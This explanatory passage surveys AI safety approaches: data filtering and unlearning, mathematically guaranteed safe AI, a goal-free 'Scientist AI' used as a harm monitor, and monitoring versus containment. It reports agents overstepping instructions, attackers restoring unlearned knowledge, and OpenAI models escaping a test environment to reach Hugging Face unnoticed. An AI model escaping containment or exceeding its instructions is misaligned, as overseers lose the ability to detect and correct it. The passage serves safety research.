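Some researchers hope to build AI that relies less on outside safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues compare filtering a model's training data to inherently safe design. If the data contain no instructions for making a biological weapon, for instance, the model may never learn how to make one. They report evidence that filtering can keep models from learning complex scientific subjects but works less well against simpler tendencies such as offensive language. Filters also make mistakes, are expensive to run and have to work in many languages. Whether a text is harmful often depends on how someone uses it.

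Filtering is therefore most promising for specialized knowledge that a model does not need. It would do little to stop an agent from overstepping its instructions, since the skills for breaking into a computer overlap heavily with those for protecting one. A model with internet access could also look up what the filter removed. Another method, unlearning, is meant to remove knowledge after training, but Ziosi and colleagues note that attackers can often restore it.

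Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose mathematical guarantees of safety in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach needs a model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. The proof may be the easiest part to trust, because a computer can check every step. Writing a specification that covers all the harm people care about is much harder, and so is building a model of the world that stays accurate. Someone still has to watch for conditions the model leaves out.

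Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. This would remove one source of danger, much as Kletz removed hazardous materials. But people may still want agents that act for them, and the researchers also suggest using a Scientist AI as a monitor that would estimate whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block it if the risk is too high.

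None of these proposals yet removes the need to monitor AI systems in use. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies quickly restricted their systems after the break-ins, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind the systems' capabilities. Containment can fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI could not have removed the unknown flaw through which its models escaped, but monitoring the test environment's outgoing connections might have revealed the escape before the models reached Hugging Face.
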